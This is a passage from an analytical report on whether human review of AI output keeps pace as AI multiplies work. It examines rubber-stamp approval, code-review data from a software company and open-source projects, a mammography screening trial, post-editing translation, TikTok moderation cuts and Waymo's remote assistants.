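| 1,000 items, a random 200 for 30 min | 100 | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| 1,000 items, the riskiest 200 for 30 min | 100 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 1,000 items, all for 30 min | 500 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

After the increase, the hurried reviewers catch 15 errors a week instead of 8, but they miss 35 instead of 2. A manager who sees only the errors that reviewers report might think the process had improved. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are the ones somebody caught.

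The table also shows that a six-minute review catches more errors than a careful reading of a random fifth, and this would hold as long as the six-minute review caught more than 16% of errors. Carefully reading the riskiest fifth does better than either, but only because the example assumes that the firm can find 30 of the 50 errors in that fifth. A firm that can't tell which items are risky gains nothing by giving up the six-minute review.

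Naito has not fitted his theoretical model to data, but he cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

### Why organisations keep the signature

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that human oversight makes a questionable system acceptable. This could explain why anyone would keep paying for approval from reviewers who have stopped reading for lack of time. Of the 41 laws, guidance papers and related documents he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. On a literal reading, an agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions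 by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. The documents that call for meaningful involvement are meant to prevent this, but none sets a standard for deciding whether an arrangement qualifies.

Green first objects that people can't do what these policies ask. In much of the research he reviews, people accept bad algorithmic advice and reject good advice, even when they have full authority to overrule it. This objection goes further than the capacity argument, under which 400 more expert hours a week in the example above would restore the half-hour reviews and most of their value. If Green is right, the extra hours could achieve very little.

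However, Green's evidence is mostly about predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't look up the right answer, whereas a lawyer can look up the cases cited in an AI-drafted brief and a programmer can run AI-written code. Green's pessimism is most convincing where nobody can check the output directly, and he leaves open how far better design could improve oversight elsewhere.

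His second objection is that ineffective oversight protects bad systems and the people who chose them. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that if a tool may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should not have let judges see the score. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

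*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives this pattern its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and an indirect reading misled the operators into switching off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, while the control room's poor design and the managers' neglect of a recurring fault got less attention.

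Elish explains how operators come to be blamed after an accident, whether or not anyone intended them to be. The writer Cory Doctorow makes the harsher claim that employers create some review jobs so that someone will take the blame. He calls a person in such a job a "reverse centaur", which *Guarding against reverse centaurs* (2026) quotes him defining as "a machine head on a human body". A centaur is a person whom a machine assists. On his website, Pluralistic, Doctorow describes a freelance writer who produced a long summer reading guide that would once have occupied dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. He infers that the writer must have used AI, could not have checked its work properly in the time available, and was in effect paid to take the blame for its mistakes. *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk* quotes him saying much the same about radiologists who oversee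 AI.

Doctorow thinks firms buy AI to save money. A hospital could pay more to give all its radiologists an AI second opinion and get better diagnoses, but he expects firms to dismiss most of their experts and leave the rest with more to check than they can manage. That is plausible, though a workload too heavy for proper checking does not show what the employer intended. An employer who badly underestimated how long checking takes would have set the same schedule, and Doctorow admits that he does not know whether the writer's boss told him to use AI.

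### Limiting the flow or paying for more reviewers

An organisation that has more AI output than its experts can check could hire more experts or accept less output. Naito doubts that hiring can work for long. He assumes that the work of reviewing grows by a fixed percentage each year while reviewers' capacity grows by at most a fixed amount. The work then overtakes capacity eventually, however much spare capacity there is at the start. If capacity is otherwise constant, multiplying it by a factor *k* delays the overload by:

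**delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(1 + annual growth rate)**

If the number of items to review grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers lets them keep up for another 2.6 years. If an AI reviewer permanently took over 95% of the items, that would be equivalent to multiplying capacity by twenty and would add 11.4 years. A limit on submissions instead stops the number of items from growing. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month.

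Hiring fails in this model because the model assumes that capacity can't grow by the same percentage as the work. If it can, the overload never happens. A company that earns money on every AI-drafted contract could, in principle, spend part of each fee on a lawyer's review, if it can find enough lawyers. A patent office can't do this so easily, and it has little control over how many applications people send. Naito limits his argument to institutions like patent offices, which take submissions from anyone and whose reviewers are accountable for errors they can't check for mechanically.

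A firm decides how many agents to run and could run fewer if its reviewers are overwhelmed, so the overload is not inevitable. Managers are more likely to slow the agents down when the firm pays for missed errors than when customers pay or an employee takes the blame. Some reviewers support spending more on review. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey at a large software company ranked better organisational support for review, and more checking by authors before they submit, among the most helpful measures. The ranking reflects what developers found useful, not a measured fall in errors.

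### The disputed questions

The three positions part on six questions of fact:

1. When AI multiplies output, how far do the review share and the review time fall, and is that because checking has become easier or because reviewers have stopped reading?
2. Can AI reviewers find errors that nobody wrote a test for, and recognise the cases they should pass to a person? Without this, sending people only the exceptions isn't safe.
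3. Do experts catch AI's errors when they have enough time? If they do, nominal review is a staffing problem. If they don't, hiring more of them mostly produces more signatures.
4. How much expert time does it take to keep deciding what counts as correct? A rule that lasts for years favours the case for machine checking, while rules that need constant revision would keep experts busy even if they never read an individual output.
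5. Do organisations hire and train reviewers as quickly as their use of AI grows, or else hold output down to what their reviewers can handle?
6. Do laws and liability rules demand a competent check, or only a human name on the decision?

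## What happened to human review when AI multiplied software output

Software offers the best evidence on what happens to review when AI multiplies output, because programmers' tools log much of the process. A programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it joins the main body of code. The reviewer may comment on lines and ask for revisions, then approves or rejects the change. Reviewers look for faults, but review also spreads knowledge of the code through the team. The logs record who opened each pull request, who commented, who approved it and when, but not how long anyone spent reading.

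### A company that set out to double its output

The fullest record comes from a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The paper treats the company's gains as an upper bound, not an industry average, because the company did not cap spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

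Because developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare each developer's monthly pull requests before and after adopting AI, then adjust for the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after adopting AI, a rise of 30%, while the comparison group's output rises 10%, the estimated gain from AI is about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). The comparison included 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did.

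Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use. The gain had reached 46% by April 2026 in the estimate that He and colleagues prefer. The raw average more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer, and the company met its target in the tenth month. The size of AI's contribution is less certain than its direction. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave smaller estimates that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

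This design measures AI's effect on output. The company-wide review figures have no comparison group, and the company was changing its review process in the same months, so they are best read as a description of how one firm coped with a surge in output.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, and by the end it labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Total output tripled while output per developer doubled, which implies that the number of active developers also grew by about half. Reviewers therefore seem to have increased roughly in step with developers, with no sign in these ratios that the company recruited reviewers specially to deal with AI's output.

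The company relied on AI review instead. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking the share reviewed by a human soon after the chief technology officer's email. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviews also became less detailed, as the share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

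These percentages don't show how much the total had grown. For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce, it was now producing 310. The next table applies the rounded shares to those totals.

| Human review received | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7× |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9× |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9× |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1× |

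People reviewed 211 pull requests, up from 89, while the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company's experience gives some support to predictions of more human review, more machine review and more rubber-stamping.

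The fall in commented reviews fits both explanations of thinner review, that checking has become easier and that reviewers have stopped reading. A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong, or may have had nothing to add because an AI reviewer had already made the same comments. Reviewers who do comment may not have read the code closely, since many comments concern only style.

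One comparison counts against the bleaker explanation. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 email, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. So reviewers were not giving AI's code less scrutiny than their colleagues' own work. But this compares two kinds of code from the same month, so it can't rule out that reviewers were reading both less carefully than they used to. Also, by the spring of 2026 only about a tenth of pull requests lacked the AI label, and those may have been unusual.

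Late in the period, the company also began using AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests, with no person involved. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026, still slower than before the surge. Among all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more work bypassed human review.

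### From reviews to hours

The company's output rose 3.1-fold, while the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell to about three-quarters of its old level, so people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before. Total review hours therefore rose unless the average review took less than 42% as long as it used to.

He and colleagues can't say whether it did, because they had review counts and elapsed times but not hours worked. A pull request that merges two days after its first review may have had ten minutes of attention, with the rest of the time spent waiting for the author, for tests or for the weekend to end.

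The company's log would look the same whether each reviewer's workload rose or fell, as an example with invented times shows. Suppose a review with a comment takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes 5. For every 100 of the original pull requests, total review time rises from about 24 hours to 45, and each reviewer spends about a quarter more time reviewing than before. If hurried reviewers instead cut those times to 15 minutes and 2 minutes, the total falls to 21 hours, and each reviewer spends about 40% less time than before.

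The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer who spent as many minutes on each one as before spent less time per line. Some of the extra length may be wordy AI-written code that is quick to read, but He and colleagues could not measure how much the added lines accomplished.

Larger data sets do not solve the problem. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose 98%, review time rose 91% and organisations delivered software no better than before. The figures probably come from Faros AI, which sells analytics to engineering managers and so has a commercial interest in bottlenecks that its product can reveal. Their meaning also depends on what "review time" refers to:

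- If it is the total time people spent reviewing, time per pull request hardly changed.
- If it is working time per pull request, total hours nearly quadrupled.
- If it is how long a pull request waited, the figure gives no indication of hours at all.

### What reviewers say about their own work

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at one large software company, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code. They then analysed 2,590 survey responses from a random sample of people who had recently commented on code there. The survey ran in July and August 2026. AI tools were available throughout the company, and 82% of respondents had used AI to help them review code.

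The median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. There is no matching figure from before AI-written code became common, but 34% of those who answered a question about coping said they now set aside more time for reviewing. In a separate question, 31% said they had assigned, or seen colleagues assign, more people or hours to review. These answers come from a single company and don't show how large the increases were. They are still more direct evidence about hours than anything in the pull-request logs, and they suggest that review time has grown.

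Reviewers spent more time on reviews, but the reviews did not become more thorough. Among respondents who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 47% said they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. More of them also felt pressure to review faster.

The focus of review also changed. Of the 322 people asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees gave two reasons. AI tools now clear up many small faults, so people can consider whether a change makes sense. Reviewers also have too much code to read line by line, so they must choose what to check. The 71% figure doesn't distinguish between the efficiency gained from AI tools and the rationing forced by too much code.

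Either way, the remaining hours of review probably demand more expertise. Reviewers need to know a product much better to see that tidy code solves the wrong problem than to spot a badly named variable. Autor and Thompson found that other occupations also demanded more expertise once computers took over the easier tasks. Juniors also have fewer simple reviews to learn from, and 62% of respondents said that their exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before.

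Some of the new work comes from authors who no longer understand what they submit. Among respondents, 49% said authors had become worse at explaining their changes, while 26% said they had become better. One interviewee described trying to coach an author's AI through review comments, but the AI eventually failed. Reviewers used to read code lightly when its author had a good record, but a trusted colleague may now submit code he has barely looked at. One reviewer said he had to treat every pull request as though an intern had written it. These problems make a proper review take longer, even if the code is no worse on average.

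AI review had not solved the problem of volume at this company, where 56% of those asked said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Respondents generally liked AI review, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviewing and 68% saying it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review, or who often saw AI-generated comments, found it no easier to keep up, and those who used it themselves reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't. Overloaded reviewers have the strongest reason to try AI, as some interviewees said they had, so this difference doesn't show that AI review was useless. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, which left almost no one to compare the rest with.

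All of this is self-reported, and some of it relies on people's memories of past reviewing. Only 9% of those invited responded, and developers annoyed by the state of code review may have been more likely to do so. Heavy reviewers complained in interviews that code authors repeated mistakes and mishandled their comments, whereas the random sample of developers surveyed said both problems had become less common. Newman and colleagues suggest that the burden may fall disproportionately on people with heavy review loads. If so, a survey of average developers will understate the demand on the most experienced ones.

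### Open-source projects still review, but comment less

Open-source projects publish their code and review history, so researchers can examine many of them at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Merged pull requests ranged from about 54,000 to 162,000 a quarter.

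They looked for traces of AI, such as the signature that some coding tools add to a change or the account name of a known agent, and found them in 17% of pull requests by the end. Many tools leave no trace, so 17% is a minimum, and the group without traces certainly contains AI-written code too. They put 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter into a third group.

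| Merged pull requests | With human review, early 2024 | With human review, June 2026 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Trace of AI | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Heaviest submitters | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

Human review of ordinary pull requests held up well. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but this gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight projects by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests. A few projects with very high output probably account for the gap.

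The review rate fell among the heaviest submitters as their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Most of that fall seems to come from projects that became active later, not from established projects giving up review. Among the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, the review rate for these accounts dropped to 29% in February 2026, then recovered to between 42% and 53% from April to June, close to where it began. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group purely by volume, so its review rate doesn't measure AI's effect.

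The fall in comments per line is more robust, since it appears in every group and among the constantly active repositories. But it is partly due to longer pull requests. Reviewed pull requests without traces of AI grew from an average of about 370 changed lines to about 600. The published figures imply that the average number of comments on each fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, or by about a quarter, while comments per line fell by more than half. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which few people would comment on.

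At the customer-support company, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests and commented on a smaller share. These open-source projects mostly maintained the share that someone reviewed, but reviewers wrote less about each line. People can therefore cut back on review in different ways, and a project that reports only its review rate may miss that reviewers are writing less.

A second analysis of public code shows review increasing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written code. This suggests that some developers trusted agents too readily at first, then returned to their normal habits.

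Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as an author checking their own work. That developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. The developer's reading should count in a forecast of expert work, because a competent person has checked the AI's output, although it is not the second opinion that code review traditionally provides.

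Agarwal and colleagues contrast their result with that of Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers of agents' code approve more and comment less over time. The two findings are compatible, since more pull requests may reach a reviewer while each reviewer looks less closely. That would also fit the pattern in Bodkin and colleagues' data.

### Adding reviewers or limiting submissions

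An organisation with too much to review can also add capacity or restrict what comes in. At the company Newman and colleagues surveyed, 31% mentioned more people or hours. 41% said that they or their colleagues required a pull request to be ready, for instance by passing its tests, before anyone asked for a review, and 18% mentioned blocking pull requests that were too large or complex. Only 11% placed extra people or hours among the two most helpful measures, compared with 27% for expecting authors to review their own work first. Such self-review moves some of the work to authors, and a count of reviewers' hours would not include the time they spend on it.

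Open-source projects have a harder problem, because strangers can submit code and volunteers have to read it. Agarwal and colleagues describe complaints that projects are receiving too many low-quality AI-generated contributions and that the burden falls on maintainers. Like arXiv, a project that accepts work from anyone can reduce the volume only by limiting submissions.

Rules can also raise the standard of review without adding reviewers. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software-security organisation, that require human review of every pull request for reasons of security and human responsibility. As submissions multiply, such a rule becomes harder to follow because of the shortage of reviewers' time that Naito describes.

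Requiring a senior engineer's approval would make the shortage worse. If a third of a company's reviewers are senior enough, each of them has to approve three times as many pull requests as when everyone shared the work. The rule increases the demand for experts, but it improves the code only if they have time to read it. They may already be under strain. Research by Xu and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, suggests that AI-assisted output concentrates maintenance on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers.

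Managers who watch only output may not notice any of this. The customer-support company's target was based on merged pull requests, so an unread change counted as much as a carefully checked one. He et al. recommend that firms also set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

### Did less human review do any harm?

The best evidence that less human review did not harm the company's software is its revert rate. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because something went wrong. Reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests, and the revert rates of developers who adopted AI did not rise. He and colleagues also checked whether developers who submitted AI-labelled changes had to repair them soon afterwards. These developers opened more pull requests of every kind in the following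 week, but were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

This deserves some weight because the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold. If reviewers had been preventing many failures that show up immediately, and nothing had replaced human review, the company should have had to undo a noticeably larger share of its changes.

But several things could have kept the revert rate flat. AI reviewers may have been accurate enough to catch what people used to catch. The company may have exempted mainly low-risk changes from human review, or developers may have checked their own work more carefully. Or human review may never have prevented many such failures, as Monperrus believes. These explanations have different implications for how many experts the company needs, and we can't tell from the revert rate which is correct.

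When output is growing, the revert rate is also a poor measure of faults that take months to surface. Suppose a firm merges 1,000 changes a month, 2% of them are bad, and it takes six months to find and undo them. It reverts 20 a month, or 2% of its monthly output. Now suppose the bad share doubles to 4% just as output starts to grow, and six months later the firm is merging 2,000 changes a month. It then reverts 40 of the 1,000 changes it merged six months earlier, which is still 2% of the current month's output, so the revert rate hasn't changed even though the share of bad changes has doubled. Many faults surface much sooner, so the real distortion is probably smaller, but the company's output was growing quickly enough for it to matter.

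The short follow-up period is another limitation. AI's share of the company's pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the records end in April 2026, so much of the code that got the least human attention was less than six months old. Reverts and quick fixes would miss security holes that go unnoticed for longer than that, as well as hard-to-maintain code that nobody has needed to change yet.

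Less reassuringly, He and colleagues estimate that at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults that developers finally had time to repair or for new ones that AI had introduced, because they did not have the company's list of reported faults. They also sorted pull requests mainly by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which may account for part of the difference.

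Newman and colleagues' interviews show how a fault can get past a review that seems adequate. One developer described an AI-written change to an email product that fixed the reported problem but would have disrupted the way people view their mail almost all the time. The team realised this only after merging it. Among respondents, 40% said subtly incorrect code had become more common, while 26% said it had become rarer. A reviewer needs to know the product well to catch such faults, because the tests pass and the code looks sensible.

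The flat revert rate is therefore fairly good evidence that the company avoided a sudden drop in quality, but weak evidence that it could do without the missing human reviews. A firm could test this directly by giving experienced reviewers a random sample of automatically approved changes, with enough time to read them carefully, and counting the serious faults they find. It could then follow the remaining changes for a year to see which failed.

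## Radiology, translation, content moderation and driverless cars compared

Researchers in Sweden have run a version of the test that the software company needed. They randomly chose whose mammograms would get less attention from radiologists, then waited to see which cancers the screening had missed. Evidence of that quality is rare, but the same four questions still help in comparing radiology with translation, content moderation and driverless cars: what happened to the volume of work, the share that a person examines, the human time spent on each item, and jobs and pay.

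### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the computer scientists who created modern AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". His reason, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, was that deep learning would do the job better within five to ten years. The ten years end this year. *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (Smith, 2025) quotes him comparing radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down.

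American radiologists are still in demand. CNN reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the field to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations, and that the job site Indeed had more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Why is AI not replacing the demand for radiologists’ services*, by the law firm Reed Smith, notes that shortages are widespread even though regulators have approved hundreds of AI imaging models.

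Hospitals have also kept training radiologists. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells to radiologists, counts 1,241 American training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026, 31 more than in 2025. The share filled fell from 98.4% to 97.6%, but about 20 more people took posts because more were available.

These figures are evidence against the prediction that radiologists would disappear, but much weaker evidence that AI creates work for people who check it. The radiologists who spoke to CNN attribute the growth to doctors ordering more scans and to an ageing population, and either would raise employment even in a hospital that used no AI. Growth of 5% over a decade is also only about half a percent a year.

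AI's effect on the time a radiologist spends on each scan is less clear. In Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), Moriarity, a radiologist who runs a large practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, says current tools add work because he has to verify what they produce: "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI." The same article cites a 2024 American College of Radiology survey in which 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said the tools' accuracy met their expectations.

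More accurate AI would not necessarily remove the need for human review. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, points out in Smithsonian Magazine's *How AI will reshape radiology* that even software that beats a skilled radiologist on average will make some mistakes a person would not. Somebody then has to check every AI decision to find the few bad ones. Bainbridge thought people do this kind of monitoring badly, and experimenters have since tested doctors on it.

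### A randomised trial of less human reading

AI could instead save radiologists time, and the Mammography Screening with AI (MASAI) trial measured how much. Under standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the trial had 105,934 participants aged 40 to 74. For half of them, commercially available software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

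This is a cautious form of selective review. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the score determined only whether a second one did too. The reading workload fell by 44% and radiologists found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Using one reader instead of two for every woman would have halved the number of readings, so the MASAI trial came close to the largest saving its design allowed. To save much more, a screening programme would have to leave some mammograms unread by any radiologist, which the trial did not test.

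The number of cancers that screening misses is a better test of its quality than the number it finds, because some of the extra cancers found may grow too slowly ever to do harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors then diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

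AusDoc's headline overstates this as a 12% cut. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 women, a difference of 11. Chance would routinely produce a gap that large between two equally good methods, since the standard deviation of the difference is about 13. The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, and the new method met that standard.

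The saving did not come with more false alarms either. The medical reference service epocrates reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was higher with AI than with double reading, where it was 73.8%.

This trial is far better evidence than the software company's flat revert rate, because the women were assigned at random and the follow-up was long enough for missed cancers to appear. It shows that one expert with AI can replace two without it in this job, but not how much of the result depended on the remaining expert.

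It also doesn't mean that Sweden needs fewer radiologists. Gommers told AJMC that radiologists could spend the time saved on other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times. In a health service short of radiologists, they can spend fewer hours on mammograms and still work as many hours overall.

### Translators who correct a machine's draft

Radiologists in MASAI still did the job they had trained for, but with fewer readings per woman. Machine translation changes the job itself. Translators who used to write the text in the new language now correct a machine's draft, which the trade calls post-editing. They have moved from production to validation, and the client decides how much validation to buy. A drug company may pay for a line-by-line comparison with the original, while an online shop may publish machine-translated customer reviews with no human check.

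Any per-word rate for post-editing, the correction of machine translations, rewards the reviewer who skims. Suppose a translator used to earn $300 a day by translating 2,500 words at 12 cents each. An agency now offers her 6 cents a word to correct machine drafts, so she must correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same. If careful correction takes longer than the agency assumed and she manages only 3,500, she earns $210, and the quickest way back to $300 is to read less carefully. Review can thus become nominal even if nobody overloads the reviewer, because the rate is based on a speed at which she can't do the work properly.

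A fall in the share of translated words that people check also doesn't show whether translators have lost work. If the shop machine-translates a million customer reviews and nobody checks them, the share falls sharply, but no translator has lost work, because the shop would never have paid one to translate those reviews. If it also stops paying people to correct its product manuals, the share falls further and translators do lose work. Only data on translators' hours and earnings could distinguish the two cases, and the arithmetic here doesn't show whether those have risen or fallen.

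### Content moderation at TikTok

Content moderators decide whether posts, videos and comments break a platform's rules, and TikTok has been openly replacing some of them with software. When it planned large job cuts in its British safety teams in October 2024, it said that automated technology removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. It also expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety worldwide that year, a total that does not separate spending on people from spending on software. Both figures come from a company statement in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024).

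TikTok's cuts continued in 2025. AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025) reports that a further reorganisation put several hundred British jobs at risk and affected moderators in South and Southeast Asia, notably Malaysia. Neowin's *TikTok letting go of hundreds of UK moderators for AI systems* cites the trade union's estimate that the reorganisation could affect a large part of the London safety department, which has about 300 people. In Berlin, moderators went on strike over job losses. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) puts the losses at 150, all in the moderation team, but *Arbeitsplatzabbau in der Content-Moderation bei TikTok* (2025), a question put to the Berlin Senate, refers to "up to" 150 posts across moderation and the TikTok Live business.

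TikTok's own employees in at least two countries now do less moderation, but it is uncertain whether people overall do less. The Guardian reports that contract workers as well as AI would take over the Berlin team's work, and TikTok told AFP that it was concentrating its operations in fewer locations. A contract worker elsewhere may replace a moderator dismissed in Berlin. That could reduce the experience brought to the job, but it would not reduce the number of hours people spend moderating.

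The 80% figure is a share of removals, not reviews, so it doesn't show how much reviewing people did. If software removes 800 videos and moderators remove another 200, the moderators may have watched 300 videos or 3,000 to find those 200. The percentage leaves out the videos they watched and left up. It also doesn't measure accuracy. It may well include wrongly removed videos until someone reverses the decision, and it excludes harmful videos that neither the software nor a moderator noticed.

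Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok AI Shift Puts UK Content Moderation Staff at Risk* gives a later figure of 85% for automated removals, though it comes from a marketing site and is a weak source. If that is right, the human share of removals fell from 20% to 15%, and total removals would have had to rise by a third for people to be removing as many as before.

TikTok says that automation makes moderation more effective. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union replies that human moderators keep the platform safe and that treating them as disposable is shortsighted. Both have an interest in the dispute, but an independent check on a sample of the software's decisions would settle it.

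### What remote assistants do for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have created a new job. Waymo, the largest American operator, employs remote assistants who respond to requests from its cars. The company described the process in a letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, published in his office's *Company responses to RAO letter* (2026). When a car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, it sends a request to a pool of assistants. An assistant certified for that type of request looks at the scene and responds, perhaps by suggesting a path. The car can accept or reject the suggestion, and the assistant returns to the pool. The exchange usually takes seconds, and Waymo says that the car resolves most requests itself before anyone answers.

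The assistants see only the situations that the cars refer to them, and they do not watch or drive the cars. This is selective review based on the machine's own uncertainty, so it works only if a car detects when it is uncertain.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Some of the cars are always parked or charging, so each assistant covers fewer than 43 cars on the road. Waymo declined to give a senator its official ratio, which it considers a trade secret.

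Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. This is less than two minutes of paid time for each of a week's 400,000 rides, including time spent waiting for requests. Covering those shifts takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. If a human taxi driver completes two rides an hour, the same rides would take 5,000 full-time drivers. Oversight therefore creates new jobs, but only a small fraction of the number that driving would require. Waymo also employs many more people to clean, charge and repair the cars, and it describes the assistants as a relatively small part of the staff who support its fleet.

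### When the fleet grows

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. This makes it a good case for seeing how oversight per car could fall while the total rises. If the number of assistants on duty depends only on how many requests arrive, the February figures imply the following for a fleet of 20,000:

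| Requests per vehicle, compared with February 2026 | Assistants on duty |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 467 |
| Down by half | 233 |
| Down by 85% | 70 |
| Down by 95% | 23 |

Requests per vehicle would have to fall by 85% for the number of assistants to stay the same. If they fell by less, each car would get less human help and Waymo would still need more assistants. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, that it expected this to continue, and that staffing would change accordingly, but it gave no rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, criticizes all seven companies it questioned for refusing to say how often their assistants intervene.

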